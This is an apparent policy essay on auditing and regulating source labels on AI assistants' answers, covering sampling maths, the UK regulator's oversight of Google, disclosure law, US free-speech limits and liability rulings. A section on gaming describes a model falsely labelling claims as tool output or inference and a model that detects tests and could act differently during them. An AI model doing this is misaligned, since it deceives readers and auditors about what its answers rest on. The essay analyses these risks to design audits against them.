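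Claims from the same answer are usually not independent, because one bad search can cause errors in several of them. The auditor therefore multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims taken from each answer and r measures how strongly errors cluster, from 0 to 1. With five claims per answer and r = 0.2, the sample grows from 456 claims to about 821, taken from 165 answers. If every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the auditor would need 456 answers, and checking five claims in each would add no information. The auditor can avoid this adjustment by taking one claim from each of 456 answers.

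A sample large enough to estimate the overall rate may be too small to estimate the rate for a particular label. If one claim in ten were labelled "not looked up", a random sample of 456 would contain about 46 of them, and the margin of error for that label would be about six points. An auditor most concerned with claims from training memory should sample them separately.

Adding questions to a flawed test makes its result more precise but no more accurate. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original dates in the passages' titles. Their rates were between 12% and 22% across three sets of questions, and they took this consistency as a sign that the finding was stable. Correcting the mistake cut the rate on one set from 16.2% to 2.4%.

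Tests of dependence also need a control in which the auditor changes nothing. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeated the earlier experiment in which researchers planted a model's own words in another document. It found that the words reappeared in 60% to 74% of new answers even when nobody had planted them, because the model had written them in the first place. Without the control, an auditor might attribute this repetition to the planted text.

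### Rates and single claims

Suppose a company uses a detector to flag claims from training memory, and 80 of 1,000 cited claims came from memory. The detector flags 80% of these (its sensitivity) and leaves 70% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training memory | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| From the cited source | 276 | 644 | 920 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

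Only 64 of the 340 flags, or 19%, are correct. A regulator that fined the company for each flagged claim would be wrong about four times in five. Under Abbas and colleagues' formula, flags that only warn readers are worthwhile when the share of correct flags exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + c), where c is the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. In this example, a miss would have to be at least 4.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

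The same detector can correctly estimate the overall share of claims that came from memory. It flags 34% of all claims and would flag 30% if none came from memory. Dividing that 4-point difference by the 50-point difference between its 80% sensitivity and its 30% false-alarm rate gives 8%, which is the correct share. The auditor can calculate this without knowing which individual claims came from memory.

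However, the estimate depends heavily on the error rates the auditor assumes for the detector. If the true false-alarm rate were 28% and the auditor assumed 30%, the estimate would fall from 8% to 4.3%. Even with exact error rates, the auditor would need about 8,600 claims to get an estimate to within two percentage points. Abbas and colleagues tried to estimate the rate from their detector's scores alone and got figures that were much too high. When they added 150 labelled claims, the error was still about four percentage points.

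A better test would change the source for each claim in a random sample and ask the question again. At a true rate of 8%, about 700 usable claims would give the same precision, if the test classified them correctly. The company would have to cooperate, since an outsider can't edit the government's website. An auditor with developer access could supply edited passages, but the result might not apply to the consumer product.

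This test also may not show whether a particular citation misrepresents where a claim came from, because it examines a new answer rather than the one the worker received. Audits can still estimate how often an assistant's citations do so. A rule about dependence should therefore set a maximum failure rate for the assistant and reserve individual penalties for errors an auditor can prove, such as a link to a page the software never fetched.

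### How the UK monitors Google

When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed an attribution duty on Google in June 2026, it asked the company for an implementation plan within a month. The plan had to cover Google's internal policies, how it would monitor and enforce them, and who would oversee the work. Google must then report every six months for the first year, and once a year after that if the CMA is generally satisfied.

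The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets a deadline of 3 January 2027 for Google's first compliance report. The report covers June to 3 December 2026, but the duty came into force only at the end of that period, so the report will mostly describe preparations. The first report to cover several months of compliance is due on 3 July 2027. The CMA expects to have Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version of each report.

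Google must describe its approach to attribution, the steps it has taken and any changes. It must supply enough information for the CMA to verify compliance, but the notice doesn't require a specific measure of accuracy, such as the share of links that support the claims beside them. The CMA is more demanding about the controls that let publishers withhold their pages. Google must report how many publishers use them and how it has made sure they work, for example by trying to make them fail.

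Several publishers and trade bodies, including the Financial Times, DMG Media and the News Media Association, wanted more independent scrutiny. Some respondents suggested an independent audit at the start to give publishers confidence, followed by continuing outside checks alongside Google's own reports. Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate, and argued that its internal processes and governance should be enough.

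The CMA decided that the plan and the regular reports made an initial audit unnecessary. If it has concerns later, it can demand information, open an investigation or commission a report from an independent expert, known as a "skilled person". Google doesn't have to carry out audits, but it must disclose the methods and results of any it has carried out.

This approach is cheaper, but the CMA will depend largely on Google's account and on complaints to learn of problems. Publishers can see whether an answer links to their page, but not whether the model used it. Without an initial audit, it will also be harder to tell whether the duty improved anything. The September 2026 audit of Google's health answers, which estimated that sources supported 57% of cited statements, partly fills that gap for health.

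The CMA's suggested measures of attribution are weak. It may look at how often Google shows links, how many it shows, or evidence of users' trust. Google could add links without making them more accurate, and in the experiment with random citations, even irrelevant links raised trust. It would be feasible to check directly whether the cited sources support the claims. If the failure rate were near the 43% implied by the health audit, about 380 independent claims would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points, not allowing for judges' mistakes.

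### How companies could game the labels

A company could label almost everything "inference" to avoid being caught with a false "retrieved text" label. An auditor can detect some of this mislabeling by searching the text the model received. If the government page states the £12.71 rate, the claim about the rate should not be labeled "inference". A rule could also require each inference to list its premises, which would make the label less convenient as a default.

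Basu warns that a dishonest model could label every claim as direct tool output. Tool receipts would still expose invented tool calls and wrong counts, but they would be less effective at catching an inference presented as something the tool returned. Giving several assistants the same questions would help an auditor spot unusual patterns. If one assistant used the "inference" label three times as often as the others, the auditor could sample more of those claims.

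An assistant can also improve its score by citing sources for only the easiest claims. Suppose an answer set contains 60 easy claims and 40 hard ones, all of which need sources, and the assistant finds good support for 95% of the easy claims and 60% of the hard ones.

| Policy | Citations that support their claim | All claims with good support |
|---|---|---|
| Cite every claim | 81% | 81% |
| Cite only the easy claims | 95% | 57% |

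The company looks better in the middle column because it tells readers less. Auditors should therefore report both figures and personally select which claims to check, including claims without citations.

A company could also recognise an auditor's account and give it a more careful version of the assistant. A model might also detect the test on its own. The largest model Abbas and colleagues tested often flagged the altered passages as seeming wrong. Even when the researchers moved dates by only two to five years, it flagged them in 7.9% of cases, while a model half its size almost never did. The larger model still repeated the altered dates, so it was not cheating, but a model that can detect a test could behave differently during one.

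Auditing answers that users have already received would make it harder for a company to mark claims more carefully only when it is being audited. The company could publish a fingerprint of each day's log before the auditor chooses which answers to examine, so that the auditor could detect any later changes. The auditor could also ask similar questions from anonymous accounts and compare the failure rates with those in the log. With 456 independent claims from the log, another 456 from the anonymous accounts, and failure rates near 5%, a gap of more than about three percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

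## Should source labels be required?

The case for a requirement rests on six premises:

1. Readers need to know what a claim rests on.
2. Assistants' answers now hide it.
3. Providers can state it truthfully.
4. Readers would use the information.
5. Companies will not supply it without a rule.
6. The benefit exceeds the cost.

### Accuracy instead of labels

Someone who asks about their pay wants a correct answer and may not care where it came from. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) therefore propose regulating accuracy directly. AI systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Certifiers would test systems before release, adjudicators would rule on disputed statements, and the standard would rise as systems improved. Source labels leave verification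 to the reader. Evans and colleagues expect their approach to take less work in the long run than having people verify every important statement, because the work of verification grows with the number of statements.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, also want a duty on providers, aimed at "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident text that contains errors, misleading references or bias. Providers would have to draw on diverse and representative sources, not just on what is most frequent in the training data, and report publicly on how they do it. Wachter and colleagues object to the EU's AI-generated notices because a reader who knows that a machine wrote something still doesn't know whether it is true. A milder version of this objection applies to source labels, since a correctly labelled claim can still be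 false.

Sources would still matter under either duty. Evans and colleagues accept that perfect truthfulness is impossible and recommend corroboration when the stakes are high. Even a perfectly accurate model would have to use an assumed age unless the worker gave theirs.

One clear advantage of source labels over a duty of accuracy is that auditing them is much less political. An auditor mostly has to establish what the software looked up. Enforcing a duty of accuracy requires someone to judge the truth, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture whoever does so. Wachter and colleagues insist that no single body should have that role.

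### What links leave out

Google responds to the charge of hiding sources by saying that its AI Overviews link to them, so people "can dig deeper and verify". The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes this reply alongside an analysis that the startup Oumi carried out for the *New York Times*. Oumi found that the overviews were correct 91% of the time, but that the linked pages did not back up 56% of the correct answers, so readers often could not have used the links to confirm a correct answer.

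It is therefore too strong to claim that assistants hide all their sources, but links disclose nothing about inference or training memory.

### Truthful labels have to be modest

Software logs can justify only modest labels, such as "found in a retrieved page", and even those need careful definitions. Cooper and Arnao (2026) raise this problem in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US policy centre. The UK regulator's draft rules let publishers withhold pages from "training" and "grounding" (giving a model search results when it answers), but did not define either term. Cooper and Arnao ask what happens if a system saves a page it fetched for one question and reuses it for later ones. They warn that, without clear definitions, Google could classify uses in whichever way suited it.

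A company could exploit a vague definition of "retrieved" in the same way. Cooper and Arnao recommend basing rules on outcomes publishers can see for themselves, such as whether an answer quotes a page word for word or links to it, and adding detailed, continuing oversight of anything that happens inside the model. For source labels, the closest thing to an observable outcome is an entry in the retrieval log.

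Evans and colleagues similarly preferred a standard of truthfulness to one of honesty, because judging honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and a system under pressure to say something false could come to "believe" it. A rule about what the model really relied on would have the same weakness.

### Would readers use the labels?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, give the best reason to expect that required source labels wouldn't help. The two law professors found several hundred statutes requiring disclosures in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, covering everyone from mortgage lenders to dog breeders. Their survey of the research concludes that disclosures generally fail to improve people's decisions. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and people have to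 notice, understand and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that this rarely happens, and that the costs usually far outweigh the benefits even when it does. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

They object to giving standard, pre-packaged information, such as loan terms, to someone facing a complex and unfamiliar decision. A source label is a few words long and changes from claim to claim, and the reader only has to decide what to check. In *TMI?*, a review of their later book, Bubb treats the best design for disclosure as an open question, which seems fairer than saying disclosure "cannot be fixed".

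Even if each label is short, someone who received ten answers a day with 25 claims in each would see 250 labels. Few participants in the experiments on citations opened the links, and nobody has tested whether readers would make more use of labels on individual claims. The premise that readers would use the labels is the least secure of the six.

Labels might help even if most readers ignored them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider acknowledge that disclosure may lead businesses to behave more efficiently. A company that had to print "not looked up" beside a legal duty would have a reason to look it up, and the worker would benefit without reading the label. But they also warn that disclosure rules can displace better regulation. A legislature that passed a labelling law might believe it had dealt with inaccurate answers.

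### Why companies might not volunteer

Wachter says that developers currently have more incentive to limit their liability and maximise profit than to make the technology more truthful (quoted in University of Oxford, 2024). Google, however, told the UK regulator that it already had good reasons to credit its sources.

Both can be right, because a company can profit from showing links without profiting from accurate labels. Even random citations raise readers' trust a little. A company that honestly labelled a claim "not looked up" might therefore lose customers to a rival that produced the same claim from memory and then added a citation. Readers can't easily tell which company is more candid, so competition won't reward candour much.

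Cooper and Arnao cite an internal 2024 Google presentation, disclosed in US antitrust litigation, that recommended not giving publishers control over grounding so that Google could make money from grounding later. The recommendation concerned publishers, not readers, so it is only indirect evidence about labels.

Large customers such as hospitals and law firms are in a stronger position than an individual worker because they can test an assistant before buying it and write source labels into the contract. The case for a legal requirement is therefore stronger for free consumer products than for specialist software.

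### The cost to readers and small providers

With every claim labelled, the payslip answer might read:

> Your payslip shows £480 for 40 hours' work (your document). The minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over is £12.71 an hour (retrieved page). Your pay comes to £12.00 an hour (calculated). Employers must keep pay records for at least six years (not looked up). You seem to be underpaid (inferred; assumes you are 21 or over and £480 is pay before tax).

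The labels add 24 words to a 46-word answer, and half of those state the assumptions. At 240 words a minute, they take six seconds to read. If they also lead one more reader in ten to spend a minute checking a claim, that adds six seconds per reader on average. At the minimum wage, those 12 seconds are worth about 4.2p.

To estimate the benefit, suppose that 5% of answers contain a false claim that matters, and that an extra check exposes such a claim half the time. The labels then prevent a mistake in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25% of answers. They are worth reading if the average mistake costs more than 4.2p ÷ 0.0025, or about £17. If only 1% of answers contained such a claim, the threshold would be about £85.

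These inputs are illustrative, but they show that the cost of a mistake depends heavily on the question. The worker could be losing £28.40 a week, while a mistake about who won a football match costs most people nothing. Labels would have no benefit if they prompted no extra checking and did not change how companies behaved.

Providers' costs are harder to estimate and fall unevenly. If building and auditing a labelling system cost £1 million a year, a company that produced a billion answers would pay 0.1p for each, while one that produced a million would pay £1. Small companies that build on a larger provider's model could pass on its labels, but they would have to label anything their own software added. A rule could exempt them, but their users would lose the protection of the labels.

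Evans and colleagues suggest keeping standards low enough that they don't typically rule out useful applications, and raising them as the technology improves. A first standard for source labels could cover only claims from uploaded documents, retrieved pages and calculations, which software already logs, and require a "not looked up" label on any figure or legal duty that appears in none of them.

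### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people say things, and two Supreme Court cases would frame a challenge to a labelling law.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

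*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or NIFLA, showed how easily a disclosure law can fail that test. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer* did not cover this notice because it concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed. This notice was factual, but the Court found that California had shown only a hypothetical harm and had imposed too heavy a burden. A billboard reading "Choose Life", for example, would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

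A source label would do well on some of these points. The label "Not looked up" is factual and describes the company's own service. "Inference" is more open to dispute, because a company may not know whether its model inferred a claim or remembered it.

The burden of labelling is a bigger problem. Adding "From training memory, not looked up" to "Paris is the capital of France" doubles the length of the sentence, a burden similar to the one in the billboard example. A label that appears only when the reader taps a sentence would be easier to defend. The state would also need evidence that unlabelled answers mislead people and that labels help. The experiment that could best provide this evidence has not been run.

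A company could also argue that *Zauderer* doesn't apply because an assistant's answer is not an advertisement. If a court gave answers the same protection as newspaper articles, it would probably strike down a requirement to label each sentence. Courts have not settled whether answers deserve that protection. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

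These limits matter much less when a government agency buys an assistant for its own use, because a customer can specify what it wants.

### Liability for false answers

A legislature could instead leave answers unlabelled and make companies liable for false ones. Each company could then choose its own precautions, such as looking up more facts or declining some questions, and nobody would have to define a claim or a source. Courts have begun to apply existing law in this way:

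| Case | What the AI stated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Canada, February 2024 | A passenger could claim a bereavement discount after travelling | The airline had to pay |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, US, May 2025 | A radio host faced an accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamm, Germany, 12 May 2026 | A clinic's doctors held specialist titles that do not exist | The court banned the claims and allowed an appeal |
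| Regional Court of Munich I, Germany, 28 May 2026 | Two publishers had links to scams | The court banned most of the claims; Google plans to appeal |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, US, July 2026 | An activist had committed sexual assault | The case continues |

Companies have had little success blaming the software. Air Canada argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Hamm court also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party. Another firm, CMS, adds that the clinic would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. On that reasoning,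 a company can't excuse a false claim by showing that its sources were good.

The Munich case is the most relevant to source labels. Google's AI Overview had confused two publishers with disreputable companies, although none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies. The Decoder reports that the court treated the overview as Google's own statement and rejected the argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Germany's highest civil court had earlier let Google wait for a complaint before correcting its autocomplete suggestions. The Munich judges refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews, partly because people can use the internet well without them. They also gave the overview little protection as free expression, since it came from an algorithm and mainly served Google's business.

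Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these rulings and others from Frankfurt and Hamburg as converging on the principle that companies are responsible for their AI systems' statements. That may be premature, because the Munich decision is not final (Connor, Deutsche Welle) and a Berlin ruling four days later rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*).

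US courts have been more cautious. In *Walters*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented the accusation against the radio host. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and soon realised the accusation was false. The judge held that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken it as fact. The host had also failed to prove negligence and admitted suffering no actual damage. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim, such lawsuits have no future. He also notes that the judge measured OpenAI against industry practice, which OpenAI largely sets, so smaller companies may find the test harder to meet.

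The activist in *Starbuck* alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge thought it too early to rule out that the AI could examine its own programming. Experiments on models' reports about their sources give little reason to accept a chatbot's statement about its own programming without other evidence.

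Liability's main weakness for the worker is that it helps only people who can prove a substantial loss. Most of these cases concern damaged reputations or misleading advertising. Even Air Canada's customer was relying on the company's statement about its own policy. A general assistant that gets employment law slightly wrong may cost thousands of people a little money each, and few of them will sue. The employer would also struggle to sue over a false suggestion of underpayment. Tedone (2026), a reputation lawyer, notes that English defamation law requires serious harm, which is hard to show when only one person saw the statement.

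Wachter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the EU. They regard liability as the most promising basis for a duty of truth, but find that existing and proposed laws miss harms that are small, intangible and cumulative. Claimants must also prove fault and causation, often without access to the company's records. The European Commission has since withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, one of the proposals they examined.

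Labels could help a claimant argue that a company was careless, for example by providing a record that its software looked nothing up. But they could also help companies avoid liability. The Munich court noted that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable, and a company might argue that a "not looked up" label was such a sign. A labelling law should therefore state that a label does not excuse a false claim.

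### Five options for the payslip answer

The ratings below are judgments, not measurements.

| Option | Labels the worker sees | Clutter | Burden on small providers | Ease of checking | US free-speech risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label on every claim | Five | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Labels in medicine, law and finance only | Five or none | High in those fields | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
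| Machine-readable labels shown on request | None until the worker asks | Low | Moderate to high | Good | Lower |
| Voluntary or procurement standard | None in most consumer products | Depends on the buyer | Low | Good for the buyer | Low |
| Liability without labels | None | None | Unpredictable | One disputed statement at a time | Low under existing law |

**A visible label on every claim** would give the worker the longer version of the answer shown above. Only this option shows all the information to someone who wouldn't think to ask for it. It would also put labels on football scores and recipes, where they have the least benefit relative to their drawbacks.

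**Requiring labels only in medicine, law and finance** would concentrate them where mistakes can do serious harm. The payslip question is about employment law, but the worker asked a general assistant, so if the rule covered only specialist products, the worker would still see the original answer without labels. If the rule covered all legal questions, the company would need software to recognise them, and the software might miss one phrased as "Is £480 for 40 hours OK?"

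**Machine-readable labels shown on request** would leave the answer as it is and add a button beside it that reveals the five labels. A trade union could also write a program to read them automatically. Few people would press the button, if their use of links is any guide. To compensate, the assistant could always display two kinds of warning: "not looked up" on figures and legal duties, and the assumptions behind a conclusion. The worker would then see warnings on the records claim and the underpayment claim. The software would have found the three unmarked claims in the payslip or a retrieved page, or confirmed them with the calculator, which reduces the danger of the implied truth effect. Of the options that would bind consumer products, this version best balances usefulness, clutter and legal risk.

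A voluntary or procurement standard would not change the answers people see in most consumer assistants. If Acas, the UK's public employment-advice body, bought an assistant under such a standard, workers who used it would see the labels. Acas could also measure whether the labels reduced mistakes before a legislature required them of anyone else. But the companies with the least reliable answers could decline to take part.

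Under **liability without labels**, the worker would still get the original five sentences, possibly followed by a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The company might look up the six-year rule to reduce its risk, but the worker could not tell whether it had.
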